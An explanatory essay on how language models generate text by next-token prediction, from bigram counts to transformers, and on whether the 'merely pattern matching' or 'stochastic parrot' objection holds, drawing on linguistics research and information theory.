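# Why next-word prediction produces coherent text: the "merely pattern matching" objection and the selection of meaningful connections

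## What does a language model do when it predicts the next word?

A large language model is a computer program that calculates how probable each possible next word is in a piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people use them to write, translate, program and look things up. Developers train a model by having it predict the next word in a huge body of text, over and over, rather than by writing in rules of grammar or a list of facts. Much of what the finished program can do comes from this training. This leads to the common objection that the program can only be joining up pieces of its training text according to how often they go together. Whether that description is fair, and how much it explains if it is, depends on what the prediction involves.

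### Tokens and probabilities

The "words" a language model predicts are really tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, or sometimes a single character or punctuation mark. A separate program called a tokenizer cuts every input into tokens from a fixed list, usually of 50,000 to 200,000. A common English word is generally one token, while a rare one takes several. By the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token is about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. The word "red" may be a different token when a space precedes it. Text in other languages often needs more tokens. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of a paper by Einstein. The difference between words and tokens seldom matters for the question of coherence, and whole words make easier examples.

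Given a context, the model outputs a next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to every token on the list. These probabilities sum to 1. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the context "So long and thanks for". In their simplified example, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A real model would also give some probability, usually a tiny amount, to each of the other tokens on the list, including poor candidates such as "of" and "wasn't".

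To generate text, the software around the model draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "all" has a 44% chance of being drawn. It appends the drawn token to the context and runs the model again. If that token is "all", the new probabilities are 0.77 for "the", 0.17 for "your", 0.04 for "our" and 0.02 for "of". The software repeats these steps until it draws a special token that marks the end. The same loop produces both haikus and forty-page contracts. It never goes back to change a token, so an unlucky draw stays in the context and affects everything after it.

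The people who run a model can also choose how to sample tokens from the distribution. They can always take the most probable token, or adjust a setting called temperature to favour the most likely tokens or give less likely ones a better chance. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against confusing the distribution with a sample from it. A bland answer is one sample, drawn using one method, and the same distribution may also produce livelier answers.

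A language model also answers questions by predicting the next word. The web is full of quizzes and FAQs, in which answers follow questions, so after "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" a good model gives "Charles" a high probability. Once "Charles" is part of the context, it gives "Darwin" a high probability.

### A model made by counting

The simplest way to obtain a next-token distribution is to count. An n-gram model predicts the next token from counts of what followed the last n−1 tokens in a corpus, that is, a collection of text. When n is 2 the model is a bigram model, and only the last word matters. In their chapter on n-gram models Jurafsky and Martin use a corpus small enough to work through by hand:

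- I am Sam
- Sam I am
- I do not like green eggs and ham

Each sentence also gets a start marker and an end marker, so that the counts cover how sentences begin and stop. The rest is bookkeeping. "I" occurs three times in the corpus, followed twice by "am" and once by "do", so after "I" the model gives "am" a probability of 2/3 and "do" a probability of 1/3. In general:

P(next word | last word) = count(last word followed by next word) / count(last word)

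| Last word | Next word | Count | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | I | 2 | 2/3 |
| (start) | Sam | 1 | 1/3 |
| I | am | 2 | 2/3 |
| I | do | 1 | 1/3 |
| am | Sam | 1 | 1/2 |
| am | (end) | 1 | 1/2 |
| Sam | I | 1 | 1/2 |
| Sam | (end) | 1 | 1/2 |
| do, not, like, green, eggs, and | the one word that follows each | 1 each | 1 |
| ham | (end) | 1 | 1 |

This table of word pairs is the entire model, and it can produce a sensible sentence that is not in the corpus. It writes a sentence by beginning at the start marker and repeatedly drawing the next word. Suppose the first three draws give "Sam", "I" and "do". After that, the table allows only one choice at each step, and the result is "Sam I do not like green eggs and ham", which is good English apart from a missing comma. Its probability is the product of the probabilities at each step, 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/18. "Sam I am", which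 is in the corpus, has the same probability.

Another run gives "I am Sam I am Sam". Its probability is lower, 1/54, but not negligible, and every pair of adjacent words in it occurs in the corpus. The sentence can repeat itself because the table has only one row of options for "Sam" and uses it wherever "Sam" appears, whether the sentence has just begun or is already complete.

More text improves the counts considerably. Jurafsky and Martin also counted word pairs in 9,332 sentences that people had addressed to a restaurant guide for Berkeley, California. The counts reflect both grammar and what people in Berkeley like to eat, since the word after "to" is usually a verb and "Chinese" follows "want" about six times as often as "English" does. But word-pair counts are not enough to produce coherent text. A bigram model of Shakespeare's complete works produced "What means, sir. I confess she?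 then all sorts, he is trim, captain."

A model that predicts the next word by counting word sequences rambles when its context is short and can do little but copy when its context is longer. A model that used the last two words wrote "This shall forbid it should be branded, if renown made it empty", which is nearly grammatical but makes no sense. With three words of context, the output included "It cannot be but so", a line from *King John*. There were only six continuations of "It cannot be" in the counts, one of them a full stop. Longer strings are rarer, so their counts are lower, and most long strings never appear at all, which leaves the model nothing to copy. Jurafsky and Martin point out that even the whole web is too small to estimate by counting what follows "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully".

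### What a neural network does instead

Like the bigram table, a large language model takes a context and outputs a distribution, but it stores no counts. Training produces a neural network, "not a table of canned completions", as Lin puts it. The network computes the distribution through a very long series of multiplications, additions and other simple operations on numbers. Training sets some of these numbers, called weights or parameters, and they stay the same for every input. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters.

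The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that is often many hundreds long. Tokens that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. In one plot that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, "sweet" lies close to "honey" and "candy" and further from "fried". A bigram table, which only counts word pairs, has separate rows for "hard" and "difficult", so the counts for one don't help predict what follows the other. A network will tend to treat the two words alike if their vectors are similar.

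A token's first vector is the same in every sentence, though, and what a word contributes depends on its neighbours. The network therefore combines information across positions, in an operation called attention. The 2025 draft of the textbook, in which Jurafsky and Martin cover the mechanism at length, gives a simplified version first:

aᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, summed over every position j up to and including i

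Here xⱼ is the vector at position j, and the weight αᵢⱼ sets how much that position contributes to the new vector aᵢ at position i. The network computes these weights anew for each text, unlike its trained weights. It compares the vector at position i with each of the others by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products, which gives a high score when the vectors are similar. It then rescales the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. In a working model, the vectors first pass through trained matrices, so training determines which tokens count as relevant to which. The model runs many such comparisons in parallel, and different ones can respond to different relations between words.

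In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", four words back. A bigram model predicts the verb from "cabinet" alone, and since that noun is singular, "is" would be a reasonable prediction. Attention lets the network add information from "keys" directly to the vector at "cabinet", which it uses to predict the next word. Sometimes the earlier words are ambiguous. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the pronoun could refer to the chicken or the road, depending on whether the sentence continues with "was too tired" or "was too wide". Jurafsky and Martin's diagram of this case shows high attention weights on both nouns, which makes sense while both readings are possible.

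After attention, each vector goes separately through another small network, and then both steps repeat on the results. A model may stack 12 to 96 such blocks, or more. At the top, the network converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token on the list, and then converts the scores into probabilities. This design, called the transformer, dominates the field. Jurafsky and Martin list GPT, Claude and Llama among the models that predict from left to right in this way. These models can use hundreds of thousands of tokens of context, while an n-gram model uses a handful.

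The network computes its distribution afresh each time, so it can produce one for any string, including a context that has never occurred before. This does not by itself make the distribution a good one, because a network with random weights also produces a distribution for every context, but its distributions are useless.

### Where the weights come from

A language model learns good weights by predicting real text, much as people did in an experiment that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, ran around 1950. Shannon had people guess a hidden text letter by letter and told them the right letter whenever they missed. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network computes a probability distribution over possible next tokens at each position in a text. The training program compares this distribution with the token that actually came next, using a measure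 called cross-entropy loss, and changes the weights very slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. Nobody has to label the answers, since the text contains them.

One such adjustment has very little effect, so training requires many of them. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Since the model uses the same weights in every context, a change that improves the prediction in one sentence also shifts the predictions in many others, for better or worse. In a bigram model, by contrast, counting one more "I am" changes only the row for "I".

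Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text, and a continuation is not always what the user wants. Jurafsky and Martin give two examples from early work on GPT. Given a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Given "Translate to French: The small dog", it continued the sentence in English with the dog crossing the road. Both outputs are useless as replies, but they are coherent and quite plausible as continuations, since one exercise often follows another on a page and crossing a road is an ordinary thing for a dog to do.

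Developers deal with this in post-training, which trains the model further on demonstrations, human preferences or checkable results so that a reply to a request becomes more probable than another request. Post-training changes the same weights that pretraining set, and so changes the distribution itself. Lin stresses that it does not add a removable filter to an unchanged model. The assistants that people use in 2026 have gone through both stages. They still produce one token at a time from a next-token distribution, but that distribution is no longer just an estimate of how web text tends to continue.

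Even so, nearly everything in these systems derives from regularities in strings of tokens. The bigram model of Shakespeare was also built from such regularities, and it wrote "he is trim, captain". A current assistant can write twenty pages on Shakespeare in which the verbs agree, the pronouns refer to the right people and the last page relates to the first. If this is all statistics over text, why is the assistant's writing coherent?

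## What does the "merely pattern matching" objection claim?

One answer is that readers supply much of the coherence themselves. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors argue this in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the paper behind the best-known version of the objection. They start from how people talk to each other. A speaker wants to get something across and has some idea of what the listener already knows, and the listener works out what the speaker probably meant. People interpret each other this way so habitually that they also do it with fluent text that nobody meant anything by.

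On this view, a language model has nothing to communicate, and its training data contains only form, the strings of a language without the intentions behind them or the things they are about. The paper therefore defines a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how the forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper's example is a passage by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, that keeps to a question-and-answer format and to the subject of Russian mercenaries. Bender, Gebru and colleagues call the passage only "seemingly" coherent because they think coherence depends on recognising someone's beliefs and intentions.

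Readers contribute to the coherence they find in a text, but they can't account for all of it. The same readers can make very little of "he is trim, captain", so if they find a current assistant's essay on Shakespeare coherent, the difference must be in the text. Coherence in the ordinary sense also means that the parts of a text fit each other, the context and the subject, and readers can check this without deciding whether anyone meant the text.

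In *🎯🦜*, the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) goes through the definition line by line. Salvaggio points out that it's easy to object to the paper's statement that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener", since much of the web is people doing exactly that. Salvaggio replies that the data records the form of this sharing but not the intent: "a dog can go to church, but it cannot be Catholic". Salvaggio has more trouble with the statement that the text isn't based on any model of the reader's state of mind, because companies use human feedback to tune their models' output to an imagined reader.

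Bender has sometimes put the objection more strongly. In a lecture reported in The Student Life (*Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*), Bender said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the model to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives a random answer whatever the question. Taken literally, this is wrong. A good model asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* will name Darwin nearly every time, and will name someone else if asked about *Middlemarch*. A more reasonable reading is that predicting text is not aimed at truth. The model names Darwin because its training text does, and it would probably name another author if most of that text did.

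In *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* (May 2026), Bender clarifies that "stochastic parrot" describes language models and is not an empirical hypothesis, and that their output remixes the training text rather than playing it back. The argument itself is in a 2020 paper by Bender and Alexander Koller, which holds that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. They illustrate it with an octopus that learns to imitate telegraph messages about things it has never seen, a story that Weil (2023) retells in *You Are Not a Parrot*.

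Even if the phrase is a description, evidence could show that it is inaccurate. "Haphazardly", for example, describes how the pieces are put together, which researchers can investigate.

### The blurry JPEG

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang offered a different account, in which the model stores no pieces of text. *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) begins with a Xerox photocopier at a German construction company. When workers copied a floor plan with three rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, the copy labelled all three rooms 14.13. To save space, the machine stored a single image for regions it classed as similar, and it had used one image for all three labels. The copy was sharp, so nothing about it suggested an error.

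Chiang then imagines a program that compresses the whole web to a hundredth of its size. The exact words don't fit, so the program keeps statistical regularities and uses them to reconstruct the gist. Chiang thinks ChatGPT is much like this program. Its hallucinations, fluent statements that are false or unsupported, correspond to the wrong room sizes. When a user asks for an account of losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence, the model fills in text between two things it has stored, as an image program fills in a missing pixel from its neighbours. Chiang adds that paraphrasing makes the model look cleverer than it is, because we assume that a student who uses her own words has understood the material.

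Chiang concedes that good compression might require understanding. The best way to compress a file of a million worked sums, for example, is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program, which can also do sums that are not in the file. Chiang cites GPT-3's arithmetic as evidence that language models had not done anything like this. GPT-3 was almost always right with two-digit numbers but right only 10% of the time with five-digit ones, and its mistakes suggested that it did not carry the 1.

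That was a fair test of GPT-3, but models have since improved too much for it to support a general conclusion. In *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* (2026), which is mainly about the parrot objection, the AI policy researcher David Manheim notes that models now reason at the level of human experts in contest and research mathematics. The analogy still explains well how an output can be both fluent and false.

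### Three claims in one

People who say that a model is "merely" matching patterns may be making any of three claims:

- (a) The output consists of pieces that were in the training text.
- (b) The model chooses these pieces by surface frequency, that is, by how often they followed the preceding words.
- (c) Nothing in the process involves meaning.

Whether a model's output consists of old pieces depends on how long a piece is. If single words count, the claim is also true of nearly every human author, though it would be a serious charge if the pieces were whole paragraphs. One can test the stronger claim by checking whether the training text contains many long runs of words from the output. Neither Bender nor Chiang makes that claim. Bender speaks of a remix, and Chiang points out that few web pages contain "245 + 821", so GPT-3 could not have memorised most of the sums it got right.

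Testing whether a model relies on surface frequency requires cases where frequency and something else, such as grammar, favour different continuations. The sentence about the keys to the cabinet is such a case, because word pairs favour the wrong verb. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026), the linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald report results on sentences of this kind for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The model gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one in every sentence with a plural subject and in 79% of those with a singular subject. People produce the right verb in such sentences about 85% of the time.

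Word frequency still affects a string's probability. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common. A string's probability therefore depends on both its grammar and the frequency of its words, among other things, which refutes the claim that frequency alone determines which words the model chooses.

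Whether meaning is involved depends on how one defines meaning, so two people could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about it. Bender holds that words get their meaning from a connection to things and ideas outside language, and that people use them to reach a shared understanding. On that view, evidence of meaning would have to show such a connection, and fluent output alone is not enough. The Stanford computational linguist Christopher Manning defends a broader view, which Weil also reports, that a description of the contexts in which a word appears gives its meaning. If Manning is right, even a table of word pairs captures a little meaning, and the claim that none is involved is false almost by definition.

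One of the three claims can be true when another is false. A kidnapper who pastes together a ransom note from newspaper headlines uses only old pieces, but chooses them for their meaning. A bigram model chooses words purely by frequency, but it can still write a sentence nobody has written before. A program that fills grammatical templates with random words from a dictionary uses neither frequency nor meaning. It might well write "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", the linguist Noam Chomsky's famous example of a grammatical sentence that makes no sense.

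So evidence against one claim may not count against the others. Writing new sentences doesn't show that a model understands them. If it chooses the right verb forms by tracking the subject, it isn't relying on surface frequency, but it might still be handling grammar without meaning, like the template program.

### Seven versions of the parrot

Manheim divides the parrot objection more finely, into seven versions, and gives a verdict on each:

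| Version | What it claims | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian | The model only follows statistical transitions between tokens | Dead, and never true of large models |
| Optimization-artifact | Its apparent competence is brittle and fails on unfamiliar inputs | Ill or dead |
| Unreasoning | Its internal process is the wrong kind to count as reasoning | Ill or dead |
| Frozen | It cannot revise beliefs, since its weights are fixed after training | Dead |
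| Teleological | It has no real goals | Ill |
| Social-normative | It cannot take responsibility for what it states | Alive, but about social standing and not ability |
| Spiritual | It lacks some non-computational ingredient, such as consciousness | Impossible to refute |

Manheim complains that the phrase "stochastic parrot" lets people who believe different things appear to agree. It also lets a critic whose version of the objection has been refuted switch to another without admitting it. The versions require different evidence. For instance, a 2025 dispute over how models fail on reasoning puzzles is relevant to whether models are brittle, but hardly to whether a model can be held responsible for a promise.

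The Markovian version is closest to the claim about surface frequency. It is named after the Markov chain, a process in which the next step depends only on the current state. Manheim states that large language models are not Markovian, which is not quite right mathematically. If a model can use at most the last 100,000 tokens, one can treat those tokens as its current state, and its output is then formally a Markov chain. But this doesn't show that the model gets its probabilities from counts, as the objection requires.

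Manheim thinks the 2021 definition describes a Markov chain, not a transformer. The phrase "stitching together sequences" does suggest this, but Bender, Gebru and colleagues knew the difference. They wrote that transformers, unlike n-gram models, can produce text that seems coherent over paragraphs.

Manheim's list also has an important gap. It mentions only in a footnote the argument that Bender now regards as the main one, that text alone gives a system no access to what words are about. Many of the list's verdicts rest on how well models now reason and generalise. This is good evidence that models aren't brittle, but someone who thinks meaning requires a connection to the world can accept all of it without changing their view.

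### Does training on text mean working by frequency?

Many people infer the method from the training. The model learned by predicting words in text, they reason, so it must work by word frequencies. Futrell and Mahowald's reply to their critics, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), sets out a version of this argument that is common in linguistics and calls it the "String Statistics Strawman":

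1. Language is a formal system that generates sentences from structures, such as phrases within phrases.
2. Language models, like Markov models, are statistical models trained on the surface statistics of strings.
3. Linguists have known since Chomsky's work of 1957 that surface statistics are not enough to characterise such a system.
4. Therefore language models do not model language in this sense.

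Chomsky argued in 1957 that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order had probably never occurred in English. A model that relies on counts would therefore treat the two alike, although only the first is grammatical. This was a good argument against simple counting. But the third step is about models that store surface statistics, and the second establishes only that language models learn from strings. Futrell and Mahowald compare inferring the third from the second to concluding that people, who learn to speak from sounds, can represent only sounds.

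A commentary by the critics Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), *Large language models are not about natural language*, comes close to this argument. They write that these models analyse "flattened" strings of words and are nothing new, since Andrey Markov published a probabilistic analysis of vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* in 1913. They contrast this with the human mind, which builds hierarchical structures by applying the same operation repeatedly. But a model can be both probabilistic and hierarchical. Futrell and Mahowald give the example of a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules for building phrases in which each rule has a probability.

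Suppose a very small grammar of this kind in which every sentence is a subject followed by "are on the table". The subject is "the keys" with probability 0.8 and "the keys to the cabinet" with probability 0.2. After "the keys", the next word is "are" with probability 0.8 and "to" with probability 0.2. After "the keys to the cabinet", the next word is always "are". The grammar gives a probability for every next word, as a language model does, and it gets the verb right because its rule applies to the whole subject, not to the nearest noun.

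The training goal therefore doesn't determine the method. A bigram model and a transformer can both be trained to give the words of a text as high a probability as possible. For a model that uses only the last word, the best solution is a table of pair counts. A transformer uses more of the text and can compute more, so it can learn other solutions. A program that memorised every line of Chiang's file of sums would predict the file as well as one that had learned to add. Their predictions would differ only on sums outside the file, such as 245 + 821.

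Ahuja and colleagues ran an experiment of this sort in 2025, which Futrell and Mahowald describe. They trained models on English-like text in which the subject always stood directly before its verb. The text could contain "I saw the key to the cabinets" but never "The key to the cabinets is on the table". Matching the verb to the nearest noun would have worked every time in this text. But when tested on "The key to the cabinets", the models gave "is" a higher probability than "are". They had learned something about subjects that the word order in their training text did not require.

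The training goal has some influence on the method a network learns. Turning "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question requires moving the second "is", and moving the first gives nonsense. In a 2018 study, networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a rule based on word order. Ahuja and colleagues used the same data with a more realistic training goal and got models that followed sentence structure. So the goal alone doesn't show whether a model follows word order or sentence structure. Futrell and Mahowald agree that a network that can represent grammatical structure does not necessarily do so, and that researchers have to check case by case. Most of the evidence so far also comes from English and a few other languages.

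"Statistical" covers more than the objection assumes. A statistical connection is any regularity in text that makes a token more or less likely given other tokens. For example, "keys" makes "are" more likely four words later. The blog post *Latent trees*, on the linguistics site Language Log, points out that if a process sensitive to phrase structure produced some sequences, that structure is implicit in their statistics. One can therefore accept that a language model is entirely statistical and still deny that it works by surface frequency.

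Bolhuis and colleagues also argue that language models can learn languages that no human community could speak. They cite studies in which models learned English text written backwards about as well as ordinary English. Children, by contrast, do not acquire rules based on linear order. Futrell and Mahowald had cited their own experiment, in which models learned English better than artificial variants of it, but the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers objected that the models did worst on randomly shuffled words, which are not a language. If Bolhuis and colleagues are right, language models are poor evidence about how children learn, but that wouldn't show that the models work by counting. If anything, a learner that can pick up so many kinds of pattern is less likely to be limited to the frequencies of adjacent words.

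### Who has to prove what?

Defenders of the objection can answer that the burden of proof lies with those who claim that the models do more than match patterns. Bender, Gebru and colleagues wrote that because the training data is only form, "claims about model abilities must be carefully characterized". One reason for their caution was that earlier models had scored well on tests of language understanding by using accidental cues in the questions, which researchers exposed by removing the cues. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, has since described the error in logic that the parrot was meant to name (*No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, 2026). People associate fluent language with intelligence, so they conclude that language models are intelligent because they produce fluent language.

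Inferring understanding from fluency alone is an error. But calling the process "merely" pattern matching is also a claim, that nothing more is involved. Someone who only declines to infer understanding from good prose has nothing to prove, but someone who says a model's word choices are based on surface frequency has proposed a particular mechanism and needs evidence for it, just as much as someone who proposes a richer one.

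Which system the claim is about also matters. *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026) points out that the phrase was coined for models trained to predict text, when further training was still new. Salvaggio, who is sympathetic to the original paper, has written in *on flocks* of "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for agentic systems, in which models carry out tasks in several steps. Such changes further weaken the inference from "it was trained to continue text", because that no longer fully describes the training or the system.

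Another common reply is that people are pattern matchers too. A few days after ChatGPT's release in 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Bender told Weil that people who argue this way want so badly for the models to be intelligent that they devalue themselves to match. In slides from a talk, Bender (2025) puts the question "how do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?" under the heading of dehumanization.

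A more careful version of Altman's reply is that evolution and development shaped human thought, yet nobody concludes that it isn't really thought. Manheim argues that a critic who dismisses a model's reasoning as a product of optimisation would have to dismiss human reasoning too, so the question is which kinds of optimisation can produce reasoning. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that matching patterns rules out understanding. But it doesn't show that language models understand anything, since two systems can both match patterns and differ in what the patterns are about. It also doesn't answer Bender, who denies that language models learn meaning because they learn from text alone, without the things the text is about or anyone to talk to.

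## Why are most of the available connections wrong?

Both sides of this debate accept that language models learn from statistical connections in text. But a large body of text contains far more of these connections than any one sentence could use, and following most of them would spoil the sentence. In "The keys to the cabinet", for example, "keys" favours a plural verb and "cabinet" a singular one, but only the plural is correct. Saying that a model follows the statistics therefore doesn't explain which connections it follows.

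### More sentences than any corpus can hold

Take a model with a list of 50,000 tokens, and consider strings of 20 tokens, about the length of an ordinary sentence. Each position can hold any token on the list, so the number of possible strings is

50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

A corpus of 5 trillion tokens contains at most 5 × 10¹² strings of this length, one starting at each token. Even if all of them were different, they would make up only about one in 2 × 10⁸¹ of the possible strings.

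This comparison is a little unfair, because nearly all of the 10⁹⁴ strings are gibberish, which a model's training data doesn't need to include. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) gives a way to estimate how many would pass as English. Shannon proved that when N is large, there are about 2^(H×N) reasonably probable sequences of N letters, where H is the entropy, the average uncertainty about the next letter, measured in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit). If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, H would be 4.75. Shannon estimated that English is roughly 50% redundant, which lowers H to about 2.4. Twenty tokens are about 80 characters, so there are about 2¹⁹⁰, or 10⁵⁷, probable strings of that length.

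Many of these would still make no sense, because Shannon's 50% estimate accounts only for patterns up to about eight letters long. Later estimates, which include longer patterns, are about one bit per letter. That leaves 2⁸⁰ strings, or about 10²⁴, still more than 200 billion times as many as the corpus can contain.

Nearly all possible strings are therefore wrong, and nearly all the acceptable ones are missing from the corpus. A string's absence from the corpus is little evidence that it is bad English, as Chomsky meant to show with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." A model that only looked up whole sentences would usually find no match.

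In practice, a model chooses one token at a time rather than comparing whole strings, which is difficult over a long text because small error rates compound. Suppose each token has a 99% chance of fitting everything before it. A 20-token sentence then has an 82% chance of containing no slip, but a 500-token page has a chance of less than 1%. Slips in real text aren't independent of each other, as this calculation assumes, but it shows roughly how rarely a model can choose badly if it is to write twenty coherent pages.

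### A chain of common pairs

A text can be senseless even though every pair of neighbouring words in it is normal English. Shannon produced an example by opening a book at random and picking a word, then opening the book at another page, reading until that word appeared, and writing down the word after it. Shannon then kept repeating the search, each time with the word just written down. The result begins "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer that the character".

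Every adjacent pair in this passage comes from a printed book, but the passage doesn't make clear what happened to the English writer. This is partly because "that" has different uses. After "writer", it could introduce a description of the writer, as in "a writer that few people read". Before "the character", it could introduce a reported fact, as in "she said that the character was based on her uncle". Each pair makes sense in its own sentence, but in the passage "that" would have to serve both uses at once, and a table of pairs contains nothing to rule this out.

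Shannon also made a sample without using pairs, drawing each word according to how common it is. It begins "representing and speedily is an good apt or come can different natural", where even adjacent words don't fit together, so using pairs had helped a good deal. He observed that the samples made reasonable sense over about twice the range used in making them, and that runs of four or more words from the pair sample fitted easily into real sentences. He concluded that a sufficiently complex random process could represent a source such as English satisfactorily. Extending the method to groups of three words would have taken an enormous amount of work by hand.

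### Predicting from the longest match

Computers can now count much longer sequences. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, indexed 5 trillion tokens of text and used the index to build a model with no fixed n. Given a context, the model finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the context that also occurs in the corpus. It then counts which tokens came next in each place where that run occurs.

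They tested this method with 360 billion tokens of the text, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test passages. It predicted the next token correctly 47% of the time, where a correct prediction gave more than half of the probability to the token the human author had used. A 5-gram model built from the same text was correct 29% of the time.

This is a good result for a method that only looks things up. The model was often right when it was finishing a long word that the tokenizer had split, such as "hippopotamus", or a stock phrase such as "born in". It was worse at recalling facts, for example when the next token began a name. Its accuracy rose above 75% when the match was at least 15 tokens long.

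Most matches were much shorter than that. The median was six tokens, so in a typical case the corpus contained the last six tokens of the context but not the last seven. The prediction was then based on those six tokens alone, without the subject of the document and often without the beginning of the sentence. Even a corpus of 360 billion tokens contains too few strings to match most contexts longer than a few words.

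Even when the corpus offered only one continuation, which was the case for more than half of the tokens in the test, that continuation matched the author's choice only 75% of the time. In the other 25% of these cases, the author used a token that never followed the matching run in the corpus.

A prediction that misses the author's word can still make sense, though. After "So long and thanks for", a model might predict "the" where the author wrote "all", but "the" can also begin a sensible ending. Shannon took a redundancy of 50% to mean that the structure of English determines half of what we write and that we choose the other half freely. Any predictor will therefore miss quite often, and 47% accuracy doesn't imply that the other 53% of predictions were bad.

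Liu and colleagues mixed the method's predictions with those of neural language models. The mixture predicted existing text better than the neural models alone, even when the neural model was Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, so the counts contained useful information that the network lacked. But in preliminary experiments on open-ended writing, the mixture didn't seem to help and sometimes made the text worse. The longest match could lead to a completely irrelevant token, and the text would then go off topic.

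### A real regularity that gives the wrong verb

Some misleading connections reflect real regularities in the language rather than accidents of the corpus. Singular nouns tend to come before singular verbs, so in "The keys to the cabinet", the nearby word "cabinet" favours "is", even though the subject, "keys", requires "are".

*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) uses this sentence to explain why a model might learn the simple rule "agree with the most recent noun". The rule is easy to apply and usually works. In Wikipedia, 95% of verbs have no noun of the opposite number between them and their subject, and only 0.25% have three or more, according to *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018). A model could therefore learn the wrong rule, and its predictions would still match the text about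 95% of the time.

No fixed number of words is enough to avoid the problem, because the subject can be as long as the writer likes. In one example from Linzen and colleagues, ten words separate "building" from "is": "The building on the far right that's quite old and run down is".

Linzen and colleagues trained an older type of neural network to predict the next word, and it did worse than chance on the harder sentences because it was following a connection that gave the wrong answer in them. Their experiment shows that a network trained to predict the next word can end up relying on the wrong connection. They also concluded that predicting words did not provide enough information to learn this part of grammar, but GPT-2's results on such sentences a few years later showed that this was too pessimistic.

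Transformers also go through a stage of matching the verb to the nearest noun. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tested small models at many points during training. At first, the models nearly always gave "is" a higher probability than "are", whatever the subject, because "is" is the more common word. Between about the 128th and 512th training steps, they began to match the verb to the noun just before it. This made them better at sentences such as "The keys to the cabinets are" but worse at "The key to the cabinets is". They improved on all the sentence types together only after that.

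In "The keys to the cabinet", both of these early habits, choosing the more common word and matching the nearer noun, favour "is" over the correct "are". People also get some of these verbs wrong, and the nearer noun affects them even when they are only reading. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) reports that readers get through the ungrammatical "are" faster after "The key to the cabinets" than after "The key to the cabinet".

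### Patterns that appear by chance

Other connections have no basis in the language. Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, argue that such patterns are unavoidable in large collections of data. They use Ramsey theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how large something has to be before it must contain a particular kind of order. They were replying to the idea, popular at the time, that enough data would make scientific theories unnecessary.

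One of their examples uses strings of zeros and ones. In 01100110, no three equally spaced positions contain the same digit. The zeros are at positions 1, 4, 5 and 8, and the ones are at 2, 3, 6 and 7. Now add a ninth digit:

- If it is 0, there are zeros at positions 1, 5 and 9.
- If it is 1, there are ones at positions 3, 6 and 9.

Either way, the longer string contains three equally spaced copies of the same digit. So do all 512 nine-digit strings of 0s and 1s. A general theorem guarantees longer patterns of this kind in long enough strings, for any finite number of different symbols.

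The nine digits could have come from tossing a coin. Someone who noticed the zeros at positions 1, 5 and 9 might predict another at position 13, but the coin would be just as likely to give a 1 there. The pattern in the first nine digits is real, but it would not help predict later ones.

Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. They argue that most correlations are spurious, because most possible databases are random, meaning that no program can describe them much more briefly than by listing their contents. There are too few short descriptions to cover most databases. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can have a description more than ten digits shorter than the string.

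This doesn't show that most of the correlations in a corpus of English are spurious. The argument counts all possible databases equally, and hardly any of them look like English, which compresses very well. The theorem also guarantees only that some pattern of a certain kind exists, not that a learner would find or use it.

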